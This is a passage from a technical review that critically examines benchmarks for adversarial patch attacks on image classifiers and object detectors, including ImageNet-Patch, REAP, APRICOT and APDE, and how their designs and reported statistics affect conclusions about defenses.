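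The test placements also come from the same range as those used in the optimization, so the patches are tested under the conditions they were made for, but on new photographs and, in most cases, a new model. The attacker has already used this mask, but it may be new to a defense trained on, say, 30×30 patches. In that case, the score measures how the defense handles one unseen size, not how it would handle others.

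Pintor and colleagues report robust accuracy averaged over random positions, which can hide a far more harmful worst position, as in PatchMap. Every photograph appears ten times, each time with a different patch, so developers could get a somewhat stricter score from the same images by counting a photograph as correct only if the classifier labels all ten versions correctly. Pintor and colleagues don't report this score, and readers can't calculate it from their averages.

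### Results for 15 models

Pintor and colleagues report clean accuracy (accuracy without a patch), robust accuracy and targeted success for each model. Targeted success is the share of patched images that the model gives the patch's target label. All three measures include images that the model misclassifies even without a patch.

The table names most of the models after their lead developer. "Points lost" is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

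| Model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Points lost | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Used to make the patches** | | | | |
| AlexNet | 56.2 | 11.3 | 44.9 | 25.6 |
| ResNet18 | 69.7 | 28.9 | 40.8 | 43.1 |
| SqueezeNet | 58.0 | 9.4 | 48.6 | 61.0 |
| **Ordinary training** | | | | |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 22.8 | 9.0 |
| MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 19.6 | 1.7 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 28.4 | 10.6 |
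| **Adversarial training** | | | | |
| Engstrom | 62.5 | 49.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| Salman | 64.1 | 48.6 | 15.5 | 0.3 |
| Wong | 53.5 | 38.5 | 15.0 | 0.3 |
| **Built for common image changes** | | | | |
| Shift-invariant network | 56.6 | 19.1 | 37.5 | 9.3 |
| Hendrycks | 76.9 | 63.2 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Engstrom, spatial | 68.4 | 49.5 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
| **Much more training data** | | | | |
| Yalniz, first model | 81.3 | 72.6 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
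| Yalniz, second model | 83.8 | 77.4 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Mahajan | 73.5 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 10.4 |

Of the 15 models tested, 12 are unseen. The other three are the ones used to make the patches, although the paper's introduction describes all 15 as outside that group.

The patches do heavy damage on the three familiar models. On unseen models the damage varies widely, and targeted success drops sharply, from 61.0% of patched images on SqueezeNet to 9.0% on GoogLeNet. The patches often raise the target label's rank on GoogLeNet without bringing it to first place, and the label is among the model's top ten for 48.2% of the images.

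The shift-invariant network is the exception, losing almost as much accuracy as the familiar models. The paper doesn't give its architecture, but its clean accuracy is within half a percentage point of AlexNet's. It may therefore be an AlexNet variant, which would explain why the patches reduce its accuracy so much.

In Pintor and colleagues' figures, the adversarially trained models lose 13.0 to 15.5 points of accuracy and the ordinary ones lose 19.6 to 28.4, although the paper describes the losses as about equal. The accuracy that remains is similar in the two groups because the adversarially trained models start lower. Adversarial training doesn't explain all of the smaller loss, since the Hendrycks model loses 13.7 points without it, and the two Yalniz models, trained on far more data, lose even less.

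### Few target labels, many errors

The Engstrom model gives the target label to only 0.5% of patched images, but it still loses 13 points of accuracy because the patches also cause other errors. Out of 1,000 images, it mislabels 375 without patches and 505 with them. It gives the target label to only 5 of the patched images, so at most 5 of the 130 additional errors are the kind the patch was optimized to cause.

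Part of the explanation must be that the patch covers 5% of the picture, always away from the border, and so is likely to hide part of the main object. A classifier may then mistake a half-hidden dog for another breed, whatever the patch looks like. The pattern may also disturb the classifier without steering it toward the target. These models were trained against small changes spread over the whole image. That may have made them less responsive to the textures that lead SqueezeNet to predict "banana", but it cannot restore the pixels the patch covers.

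A developer who reported only targeted success could therefore claim that a model resists 99.5% of attacks while it mislabels half the images. The low success rate is accurate for an attacker who wants one particular label, but robust accuracy is the relevant measure for one who only wants the classifier to be wrong. Even robust accuracy overstates the model's resistance here, because all ten patches in the dataset are targeted. Pintor and colleagues note that the same method can make untargeted patches, which push the classifier away from the true label toward any other. Such patches would probably cause more errors.

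### Random patches and 127 models

In a larger experiment, Pintor and colleagues tested 127 publicly available models on the adversarial patches and, to control for occlusion, on randomly generated ones.

Pintor and colleagues report that, across the models, clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on images with random patches and 0.85 with accuracy on images with adversarial patches. Squaring these correlations, a linear fit on clean accuracy explains about 98% of the variation between models for random patches and 72% for adversarial ones. The remaining 28% for adversarial patches could reflect differences in robustness to the pattern, mixed with differences in how well the patches transfer.

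The adversarially trained models lie above the line for adversarial patches, so they keep more accuracy than their clean accuracy would predict. Pintor and colleagues add that this advantage is much less clear than the one these models have against the small changes they were trained to resist. The models with extra training data also lie above the line, but closer to it.

The paper plots the random-patch results as one dot per model and lists no values, so a reader can't subtract them from the adversarial results to find out how many of the Engstrom model's 13 lost points come from the pattern. The correlations are easier to use than the p-values printed beside them, some of which can't be right. The paper gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁰ for a correlation of −0.11 between robust accuracy and top-ten targeted success, but the same correlation across 127 independent models would have a p-value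 of roughly 0.2.

A model's rank by robust accuracy on this dataset depends largely on its clean accuracy. MobileNet ranks above the Engstrom model, with 54.1% robust accuracy to 49.5%, although it loses 6.6 points more to the patches. The leaderboard that Pintor and colleagues envisage would be more informative if it listed each model's accuracy with random patches next to its robust accuracy.

### What a transfer test can establish

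Almost every result above comes from a transfer test, since nobody re-optimized the patches against the 12 unseen models. Such a test has a simple logical limit. For a classifier f, write R_f(δ) for its robust accuracy against the pattern δ, averaged over the images and placements of the test. For any ready-made pattern δ₀,

min over δ of R_f(δ) ≤ R_f(δ₀).

The most harmful patch for a model f does at least as much damage to f as any patch made for other models. The transfer score is therefore an upper bound on f's robust accuracy against patches made for it. A low score shows that the model is vulnerable, but a high score may mean either that the model resists patches or that these particular patches don't work well on it.

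MobileNet has ordinary training and no defense, yet the patches produce their target label on only 1.7% of images. A developer could put a filter in front of MobileNet that returns every image unchanged, report a targeted success rate of 1.7% for the "defended" model, and compare it with SqueezeNet's 61.0%. Testing the same model with and without the defense would fix this problem, but a defense may still change the model just enough that the old patches stop working, while new ones would work as well as before. This happened to the adversarially trained detector of Zhang and colleagues, which did far better against transferred clothes than against clothes made for it.

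The gap between the ceiling and the true value also varies by model, so model A can score higher than model B on ImageNet-Patch but lower when each is tested against patches made for it. The dataset may therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as misjudge how robust each one is.

Pintor and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that attacks on the model under test would be more accurate, and recommend the dataset as a preliminary check for picking out promising defenses. They also argue that researchers have tailored defenses too closely to existing benchmarks, and that developers should test on a wider set of them. ImageNet-Patch fits that advice well as one test among several, but on its own it would be another narrow benchmark, because its ten patterns all come from a single attack method. Anyone can also download the patterns and tune a defense on them.

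ImageNet-Patch is useful as a preliminary check. A full run takes 50,000 passes through the classifier and no tuning, and two laboratories that test the same model should get the same result. Pre-made patches can also catch a kind of false robustness that re-optimized attacks may miss. Some defenses make gradients hard to calculate, so a new attack that relies on them fails, while a pre-made patch needs no gradients.

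Optimizing new patches against a single model takes less compute than training a classifier on ImageNet, which weakens the compute argument for using pre-made ones. Repeating the same procedure would take 5,000 × 20 = 100,000 forward and backward passes through the network for each patch, or a million for ten patches. One pass through ImageNet's training set already involves 1,281,167 images, and training a classifier normally takes many such passes. A developer with enough compute to train a defense on ImageNet can therefore make ten patches for it. Re-optimizing for all 127 models would take far more compute, and a defense with steps that block gradients would need a more carefully designed attack.

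In an early version of the paper, Pintor and colleagues suggest that attackers could fine-tune the finished patches, which might take less computation than starting from random values. They didn't test this. A full protocol would still need attacks re-optimized for each defense, which a later section covers.

### Ninety photographs of printed patches

The published version of the paper adds a test with real objects. The researchers printed the ten patches and photographed each one with a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, in three different positions and rotations. That makes 90 photographs, on which they tested the same 15 models. Some of the results:

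| Model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 45.6 | 22.2 | 34.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 42.2 | 31.1 | 6.7 |
| MobileNet | 78.9 | 34.4 | 2.2 |
| Inception v3 | 72.2 | 13.3 | 15.6 |
| Engstrom (adversarial training) | 33.3 | 22.2 | 4.4 |
| Hendrycks | 83.3 | 32.2 | 10.0 |
| Yalniz, second model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Pintor and colleagues conclude that the printed patches are less effective than the digital ones but follow the same pattern. This is right for targeted success on the three familiar models. On SqueezeNet, the success rate falls from 61.0% with digital patches to 34.4% with printed ones. Pintor and colleagues suggest print quality and lighting as reasons.

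Accuracy, however, fell further with printed patches than with digital ones on eight of the 12 unseen models. The Hendrycks model lost 51 points in the printed test, compared with 14 in the digital test. This is probably because the printed patches hid a larger part of the objects (a lemon, for example, is small), since printing is unlikely to have made them so much more adversarial. But the paper doesn't give the size of the printed patches or the share of the object that they covered. It also doesn't include photographs with random printed patches, so the printed test lacks the control that the digital one has.

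The sample is also small. Each photograph accounts for 1.1 percentage points, so the Engstrom model's targeted success of 4.4% represents four photographs. The test uses only three objects, so a model that has trouble recognizing lemons is at a disadvantage in a third of it. The experiment does establish that printed patches can still produce their target label, sometimes on models that weren't used to make them. I would not use it to rank models, and it doesn't show how patches of other sizes would perform, because the researchers didn't vary the size in a controlled way.

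### How others have used the dataset

In PatchMap, Kimhi and colleagues kept the patterns but changed the mask, which adds some of the positions that ImageNet-Patch lacks. Roughly 40% of the placements where their 50×50 patches fit in the image lie outside the 68-pixel limit, where the patches were never placed during optimization. PatchMap also adds smaller sizes by shrinking the patches. But Pintor and colleagues had optimized the patterns only at 50×50, and shrinking them from 2,500 pixels to 100 removes much of the fine detail. The results for small patches therefore likely understate what an attacker could do with a patch made at that size. PatchMap also leaves out the rotations used in ImageNet-Patch.

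Kumar and Agarwal left the patches unchanged and added noise at one fixed strength to the rest of the picture, similar to what a camera might produce in poor light. Besides the patch-detection experiment described earlier, they measured the robust accuracy of ImageNet classifiers and the patches' success rate, first with the patches alone and then with the noise added. The noise makes the test more realistic in one respect, but it adds no new cell to the threat grid, since the size, shape, placement and number of patches stay the same.

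Their detector's poor results on unfamiliar patches are also a reason for caution about both training and testing on ImageNet-Patch. A developer who trains on all ten patches has no unseen pattern left in the dataset for testing. Holding some back would help a little, but they would still have the same size, shape and attack method as the rest.

The sample script released by Pintor and colleagues stops after ten batches of five images, all with the "banana" patch. That is fine as a demonstration, but a developer who reported its output unchanged would be estimating robust accuracy from only 50 images. The standard error would be about seven points when the accuracy is near 50%, and each run would use a different set of images.

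ImageNet-Patch is for classifiers only. Zheng and colleagues have since built a large dataset for object detectors, which uses different attacks and measures and is covered in its own section below.

Pintor and colleagues chose the test images of RobustBench partly in the hope that the leaderboard would include their dataset, but it doesn't appear to have done so. The RobustBench project describes its starting point as three kinds of change to an image, none of which is a patch: perturbations with a limit on the change to any one pixel value, perturbations with a limit on their overall size, and common corruptions. A typical limit on the change to a pixel value is 8/255, about 3% of its range, whereas a patch can change a pixel by the whole range. A high place on the leaderboard is therefore no evidence that a model withstands patches of any size.

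## REAP: patches of real-world size on road signs

For a patch on a road sign, physical size matters more than size in pixels, because an attacker has to print a sticker and put it up. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for object detectors that states patch size in inches. It contains 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection. For each sign, it supplies the settings for rendering any digital patch so that it looks stuck to the sign.

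The attacker wants the detector to miss the sign or mistake it for another kind. In the main tests, the attacker optimizes one patch per kind of sign, with full access to the detector under test. Unlike ImageNet-Patch, REAP is therefore not limited to transfer tests.

### Rendering a patch onto a sign

Each sign has two transforms, the first of which adjusts a patch for the viewing angle. A program traces the sign's outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it, and picks four reference points, such as four corners or the ends of an ellipse's two axes. Four points are enough to calculate how a flat patch would look from the camera's position. A triangle has only three corners, so triangular signs get a simpler transform that can stretch and slant a patch but can't make its far side look smaller. The researchers checked all the annotations by hand and corrected the errors.

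The second transform adjusts the patch for lighting by multiplying every pixel value by a contrast factor α and adding a brightness term β. Both are set from the real sign's pixel values, so that black in the digital patch becomes the 20th percentile of those values and white becomes the 80th. A patch on a sign in deep shade therefore comes out dark and low in contrast.

With g for the viewing-angle transform, the patched image is

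x′ = (1 − g(m)) ⊙ x + g(m) ⊙ g(αδ + β).

This is the mask formula from the first section, except that m and δ now describe a patch on a sign seen from the front, and g maps both into the photograph. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker can optimize δ through the whole rendering process.

To test the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and then rendered the same patches onto the patch-free photographs. The average color error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full perspective transform placed the patch corners more accurately than shifting and scaling alone. The comparison does not test whether a detector misses the same signs in the real and rendered pictures.

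### Patch size in inches

The benchmark has two versions. REAP uses the 100 most common kinds of sign, while REAP-S sorts the signs into 11 classes by shape and size, such as octagons, small diamonds and large diamonds. Each REAP-S class has one assumed physical size, taken from US government guidelines for expressways. Octagons are 36 inches across, squares about 24 inches, and small rectangles 18 by 24 inches.

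At these sizes, a 10-inch patch spans 10/36 of the width of a 36-inch octagonal sign, so it is 25 pixels wide on a stop sign 90 pixels wide and 10 pixels wide on one 36 pixels wide. A single cell of the threat grid therefore includes both near and distant signs, a variation that ImageNet-Patch lacks.

The patch sizes in inches are nominal, because stop signs come in widths of 24, 36 and 48 inches and the photographs don't show how wide each sign is. A "10-inch" patch would be 6.7 inches wide on a 24-inch sign and 13.3 inches on a 48-inch sign. Its true area could be anywhere from 44 to 178 square inches, a fourfold range, while neighboring sizes in the benchmark differ only by a factor of two. Many of the signs are also from outside the United States and may follow other standards. Hingun and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that their approximation is more realistic than having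 every patch cover, say, 10% of its sign.

Within each sign class, the benchmark holds constant the share of the sign that the patch covers, but this share differs between classes. A 10×10-inch patch covers about 9% of an octagon, 15% of a circle, 18% of a square and 23% of a small rectangle. Coverage seems to affect the attack's success. Against an undefended Faster R-CNN, the patch's success rate was 62% to 89% on small diamonds, squares, triangles and small rectangles, the four classes where it covers the largest share, and 4% to 34% on the other seven. The signs also have different markings, so coverage may not be the only cause. The 39% average for the 10×10-inch patch does not show this large difference between lightly and heavily covered signs.

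That average also gives every class equal weight, although REAP-S has 7,971 circles and 133 pentagons. Weighting the classes by the number of signs in each would lower the average to roughly 32%.

### Three patch sizes

The main size grid has three cells:

| Name | Patches | Total area (square inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | one 10×10 inch | 100 |
| Medium | one 10×20 inch | 200 |
| Large | two 10×20 inch | 400 |

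From medium to large, the area doubles and the number of patches goes from one to two. If a detector does worse, a reader can't tell whether the cause is the larger covered area or the use of two separate patches. The step from small to medium has a similar problem, because the patch becomes a rectangle as its area doubles.

Two more test conditions would help: two 10×10-inch patches, which have the same total area as one 10×20-inch patch, and a single 20×20-inch patch, which has the same area as two 10×20-inch patches. Running them would have been practical, since Hingun and colleagues say a full evaluation takes about five hours or less on one graphics processor, not counting the time to optimize the patches.

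The two 10×20-inch patches in the largest cell also can't lie side by side on a small rectangle, which is 18 inches wide and 24 inches high, so they have to overlap or extend past its edge. Their combined area is 92% of the small sign's area, but only 23% of a large rectangle's.

### Adversarial training and unknown training sizes

Hingun and colleagues tested three detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO. They trained two versions of each, one normally and one adversarially, on a separate dataset of traffic signs. During adversarial training, a five-step attack made a new patch for each sign at a random location, to keep the detector from overfitting to one position.

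Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the size of these training patches, so readers cannot tell from the paper which of the three test sizes were unseen. They would have to look in the released training code. Hingun and colleagues count it as an advantage that adversarial training makes no assumption about patch size or number. This is true of the method, but every training run has to use patches of some size, and the resulting detector may depend on that size.

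The table gives miss rates on REAP, averaged over the classes. A sign counts as missed if the detector doesn't find it or gives it the wrong class.

| Detector | No patch (%) | Small (%) | Medium (%) | Large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| YOLOF | 18.5 | 33.7 | 42.7 | 72.8 |
| DINO | 14.1 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 62.8 |
| **Adversarial training** | | | | |
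| Faster R-CNN | 3.1 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| YOLOF | 21.0 | 22.5 | 27.1 | 57.7 |
| DINO | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training is an effective defense against current practical patch attacks. The small-patch column supports this conclusion, since adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF miss hardly any more signs with a small patch than without one.

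With the large patches, the conclusion does not hold for YOLOF, which misses more than half of the signs. Counting only the misses that the patch adds gives one measure of the protection. A small patch adds 15.2 points to the ordinary YOLOF's miss rate, and adversarial training cuts this to 1.5 points, a reduction of 90%. The reduction is 75% for the medium patch and 32% for the pair of large patches. For Faster R-CNN, the corresponding reductions are larger, at 94%, 83% and 76%.

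One would expect this pattern if the developers had trained on small patches and the protection carried over poorly to larger ones. It could also appear if they had trained on all three sizes, since larger patches hide more of the sign and give the attacker more pixels. Knowing the missing training size would help separate these explanations. So would an occlusion control, such as a plain gray patch at each size, but the experiments don't include one.

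Faster R-CNN's good result also depends on the version of the benchmark. On REAP-S, the adversarially trained model misses 17.4% of signs without a patch, 18.7% with the small patch, 33.8% with the medium one and 59.3% with the large pair. On REAP, it misses 13.9% with the large pair. This is surprising, because Hingun and colleagues describe REAP-S as the version that intuitively favors the defender. One possible reason is that the attacker had 50 images per class for optimizing the patches on REAP-S and only five on REAP. Another is that on REAP-S the detector also has to tell small, medium and large rectangles apart, which must be hard in a photograph taken from an unknown distance.

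In their conclusion, Hingun and colleagues write that clearly visible patches fool an undefended model on less than 28% of signs and a defended one on only 1%. These figures match only the results for DINO, the model with the lowest rates. With the small patch on REAP-S, undefended DINO was fooled on 28.0% of signs, and Faster R-CNN and YOLOF were each fooled on about 39%. With the defense, the rates were about 1% for DINO, 5.1% for Faster R-CNN and 12.7% for YOLOF.

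### Why DINO does better with patches

The adversarially trained DINO misses 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.2% with a medium one, so the attack oddly improves the detector's results. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to some of the adversarial patches, and they also write on their conference poster that adversarial training seems to overfit to the attack.

The REAP paper doesn't explain how overfitting would reduce misses, but DINO may have learned to treat an adversarial texture as evidence that a sign is there, because the patches always appeared on signs in training. Patches made for other models also raised its mean average precision (mAP, the average precision over all classes and a range of overlap thresholds) on REAP-S, from 65.7% without patches to 79.6% with patches made for the ordinary DINO and 76.1% with patches made for the adversarially trained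 YOLOF.

If this is the reason, the low miss rate is weak evidence of robustness. DINO might do worse with a patch whose texture it doesn't recognize, or mistake a patch on a wall for a sign. REAP puts patches only on signs, so it doesn't test for that mistake. An occlusion control would be a simple way to check whether DINO responds to the patch's texture.

As an extreme case, Hingun and colleagues tested a patch that covers the entire sign. The other five detectors missed over 99% of the signs in REAP-S, but the adversarially trained DINO missed only 66%. It missed just 1.9% of the small diamonds and 9.0% of the small rectangles, but 94.6% of the large diamonds and all the large rectangles. Apparently it recognized the outline and then assigned nearly every sign of that shape to the same size class. On REAP, where many kinds of sign share an outline, the same attack succeeded on 78% of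 signs.

### Attacks made for a single sign or another model

Because the results looked favorable, Hingun and colleagues checked whether their attacks were too weak. They first made a separate patch for each sign in REAP-S instead of one per class. This gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, since nobody knows in advance exactly how a camera will see the sign. They also applied unmodified patches that had been made for other detectors or for synthetic signs. All these patches were 10×10 inches. The table gives the ASR, calculated only over signs that the detector recognized before the attack.

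| Adversarially trained detector | One patch per class (%) | One patch per sign (%) | Strongest transferred patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.1 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| YOLOF | 17.7 | 28.2 | 13.5 |
| DINO | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

The 17.7% for YOLOF is higher than the 12.7% in the paper's main results, which use DPatch, the same attack used in training. It matches the appendix's figure for another attack, RP2. If the 17.7% does come from RP2, YOLOF did worse against the attack it hadn't trained on. Faster R-CNN did not do worse against RP2, which succeeded on about 2% of its signs.

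Making a patch for each sign tripled the success rate against Faster R-CNN. It also lowered DINO's mAP to 63.7%, slightly below the 65.7% it had without a patch. DINO's better results with patches therefore don't extend to every pattern, which fits the suspicion of overfitting.

Hingun and colleagues take the low transfer results as a sign that the detectors' robustness isn't merely gradient masking. Faster R-CNN is a partial exception. A patch made for the adversarially trained YOLOF fooled Faster R-CNN on 7.0% of signs, compared with 5.1% for patches made for Faster R-CNN itself, so the direct attack must have missed better patches.

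They also describe the success of the sign-specific attack as an upper bound for all the other attacks, which would be true if that attack always found the best patch. But they ran it for only 100 steps, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary attack, because even 100 took about a week of computing. Rao and colleagues found that errors can rise sharply between 100 and 1,000 steps, so the true bound may be well above 16.0% for Faster R-CNN.

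The larger gap is that the sign-specific and transferred attacks used only the small patch. It is therefore unknown how the adversarially trained detectors would handle a pair of 10×20-inch patches made for a single sign, though two of the three already did poorly against the large patches. At the end of these experiments, Hingun and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and ask for further research, but their final summary omits this caution.

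Later work on detecting people shows that adversarial training can help against larger attacks. *PBCAT* reports average precisions of 60.2% and 56.4% for its adversarially trained Faster R-CNN against two kinds of adversarial clothing texture. These results make the general approach more credible, but they don't cover the patch sizes missing for road signs.

### Synthetic signs, lighting and placement

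Many earlier researchers tested patches on a clean drawing of a sign pasted at a random place in a photograph. Hingun and colleagues set up such a test, with one drawing per class and rotations of up to 15 degrees, and compared it with REAP-S. The table gives ASR.

| Detector | Small, synthetic (%) | Small, REAP-S (%) | Large, synthetic (%) | Large, REAP-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | | | | |
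| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |
| **Adversarial training** | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 43.9 | 5.1 | 98.8 | 53.6 |
| YOLOF | 73.4 | 12.7 | 98.9 | 64.3 |
| DINO | 22.6 | 0.1 | 52.7 | 4.3 |

The synthetic test makes every attack look stronger, but by varying amounts. With large patches, adversarial training appears useless for Faster R-CNN in the synthetic test, where it lowers the attack's success rate only from 99.6% to 98.8%, but on REAP-S it lowers the rate from 82.0% to 53.6%. With the small patch, the attack fooled the ordinary Faster R-CNN on 98.8% of synthetic circles and 26.2% of real ones, but on 99.9% of synthetic small diamonds and 89.1% of real ones. The synthetic results therefore don't show which signs are most vulnerable. They also depend heavily on settings such as the range of rotation,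 which changed the success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points for many signs.

Lighting accounts for much of the difference. Without the lighting transform, mAP under attack fell from 47.4% to 30.6% for the ordinary YOLOF and from 53.2% to 39.3% for Faster R-CNN. Replacing the perspective transform with simple shifting and scaling lowered the two scores by only 1.4 and 3.3 points. A patch at full digital contrast is evidently much more harmful than one that matches the lighting on the sign.

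The results also depend on the percentiles used in the lighting transform. Hingun and colleagues matched black and white to the 20th and 80th percentiles of the sign's pixel values. When they used the 5th and 95th instead, YOLOF's mAP fell to 41.7%, and with the 30th and 70th it rose to 50.4%. They chose the 20th and 80th because these fitted their photographs best, but that choice is based on 44 photographs of 11 signs. If printed patches usually have more contrast than this setting allows, REAP makes all detectors look somewhat too robust.

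Hingun and colleagues also list patch placement among the most important factors, but they report no experiment that varies only the patch's position on the sign. Their comparison of perspective with simpler transforms changes how the patch is drawn, not which part of the sign it covers. REAP's users could test different positions, since they can supply any mask. So far, its published results concern patch size and number, so a developer who wants to know about unseen positions would have to run a search like those in the section on patch positions.

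### APRICOT's photographs of printed patches

REAP's rendering, however good, is still a simulation. *APRICOT* (2019) describes a dataset that avoids this problem by using photographs of printed patches in real scenes. The attackers designed those patches to make three detectors report nonexistent objects from ten classes, whereas the patches in REAP hide or disguise real signs.

The dataset contains 1,011 photographs of 60 patches. *Segment and Complete* (2021) describes a split with six patches (138 photographs) for development and the other 54 (873 photographs) for testing. A developer who keeps to this split tests the defense on patterns that weren't used to develop it, printed and photographed under real conditions.

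But the size, shape and position of each patch in APRICOT are fixed in the photograph, an inflexibility that Hingun and colleagues criticize. Testing a larger patch would require printing it and photographing the scene again. Re-optimizing the patches against a new defense would require the same work, so APRICOT, like ImageNet-Patch, provides only a transfer test.

*Segment and Complete* comes with hand-drawn masks for all the patches in APRICOT's photographs, so a developer could calculate each patch's area fraction and report results separately for small and large patches. This comparison would be weaker than a controlled one, because a patch that looks small may be far from the camera, which also makes its pattern blurrier.

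## APDE: eleven defenses compared on person detectors

The published REAP results cover one defense, adversarial training, on road signs. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 existing defenses on finding people in photographs. They built a dataset called APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation), with 94 patches and 94,000 images. Two of the defenses are certified. The other nine have no proof, and all of them work by finding and removing the patch.

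### Ninety-four patches from 13 attacks

An "attack" in APDE is a published method for making patches. Zheng and colleagues ran eight of the 13 attacks on all 11 detectors, which gave 88 patches. They ran the other five on only one or two detectors, which added six patches, including two from the AdvCloak attack and one from AdvTshirt.

Several of the 13 attacks are variants of the same method. Three of the eight main ones are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch. TC-EGA and TCA are the same texture attack with and without a generator network. AdvPatch optimizes the pixels directly, while GNAP and DM-NAP use image generators to make patches that look like dogs. The eight main attacks therefore represent five methods, which account for 88 of the 94 patches, including 33 from T-SEA.

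Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs of people from the test sets of INRIA-Person and COCO and padded or resized them to 416×416 pixels. For the hiding attacks, they attached a copy of the patch to every labeled person, so photographs with more labeled people have more patches. They don't give a patch size for these attacks in their description of the dataset. Every patch lies on a person, so the main comparison doesn't test position.

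The appearing attack places a patch 30 to 80 pixels long at a random location in a photograph without people. A square patch of that length covers 0.5% to 3.7% of the image.

Zheng and colleagues call the setting white-box because the attacker had full access to each detector when making patches for it. The attacker had no such access to the defenses, and in the main comparison nobody re-optimized the patches against a defended detector, so that comparison is a transfer test for the defenses.

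### Which patches are in the training set

APDE has 56,400 training images and 37,600 test images, a ratio of 6:4. Zheng and colleagues don't state how they divided them, but at least one patch must appear in both sets. Each patch has 1,000 images, so a training set made of whole patches would contain a multiple of 1,000 images, which 56,400 is not.

The training set most likely includes all 94 patches, since 600 images of each gives 94 × 600 = 56,400, exactly the published number. Zheng and colleagues also illustrate a retrained defense with a T-SEA patch that they say was in its training data. A developer who uses the standard split would then be testing on new images of patches already used in training. The photographs may overlap as well, because the hiding patches appear to share the same 1,000 scenes.

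An earlier dataset, GAP, has a documented split. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contains 25 patches and 9,266 images, with 5,617 images for training and 3,649 for testing. The paper's supplement says that seven of the patches appear in both the training and test sets, and the other 18 only in the test set. It also lists separate scores for nearly every kind of patch, so readers can look up results for patches absent from training.

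GAP also has weaknesses. About nine in ten training images carry a T-SEA patch. Wu and colleagues sort the test patches into three "generalization levels" by how well a baseline model detected them, so the levels might differ with another model. Patch size also varies with patch type, with a scale setting of 0.2 for all natural-looking patches and 0.15 for most others. If this setting scales the edges, patches at 0.2 have 78% more area than those at 0.15.

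The composition of GAP also affects the APDE results, because Zheng and colleagues trained one of their 11 defenses, NAPGuard, on GAP. Three of the eight main attacks in APDE are versions of T-SEA, and NAPGuard's training data already included patches from that method. Both datasets also use INRIA-Person and COCO test photographs, so NAPGuard may have been trained on some of the same scenes.

### Mean and minimum scores

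For each defense and detector, Zheng and colleagues report the mean AP@0.5 for people across the hiding attacks and the lowest AP@0.5 under any one attack. The overall mean is the average across the 11 detectors, and the overall minimum is the lowest score on any of them. The last column gives AP@0.5 on images without patches.

| Defense | What it looks for | Mean (%) | Minimum (%) | No patch (%) |
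|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |
| NutNet | regions that a network trained on clean images can't reconstruct | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | segments that don't fit their surroundings | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | patches, with a detector trained on them | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | abrupt changes between pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Adyolo | patches, as an extra class in a YOLO detector | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
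| SAC (Segment and Complete) | patches, with a segmentation network | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | regions of high entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | unusually strong responses inside the network | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | differences found by a diffusion model | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

The three best defenses have mean scores within 0.6 points of each other, but their minimum scores are far apart. PAD and NAPGuard also swap ranks between the two measures, so a developer could justify choosing either one by picking the measure that favors it.

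But the swap depends on a single detector. PAD's 40.99 comes from CenterNet, and its next-lowest result, 53.67, is above NAPGuard's minimum. PAD has the higher minimum on six of the 11 detectors, and its 11 minimums average 66.1, compared with 64.7 for NAPGuard. The overall minimum is useful for spotting the worst known combination but a poor basis for ranking two defenses this close. NutNet comes first on the overall mean, the overall minimum and the average of the minimums.

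Zmask's results vary much more around their mean of 56.71. The worst, 6.43, is on DDETR, which averages 4.56 AP@0.5 without a defense. Zmask therefore provides almost no protection against the attack that produced this result.

Some scores in the study are far below the minimums published in the table. SAC scored 4.17 against AdvCloak, and Adyolo scored 8.19 against AdvTshirt. Zheng and colleagues evidently took the minimum only over attacks they had run on every detector. Including the other attacks would put SAC in last place instead of Zmask.

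Defenses can also make a detector less accurate. On YOLOv7, the attacks were fairly weak and left the undefended detector with an average AP@0.5 of 65.14. NutNet lowered this to 63.66 and also lowered the detector's score on clean images from 95.58 to 87.20.

PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. DIFFender's published code was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of it, and the original might perform better than their version.

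### Larger patches

Zheng and colleagues found that the defenses locate larger patches more accurately but protect person detectors less well against them. They show this in a plot, but don't explain in the text how they chose the sizes or whether they optimized new patches for each size.

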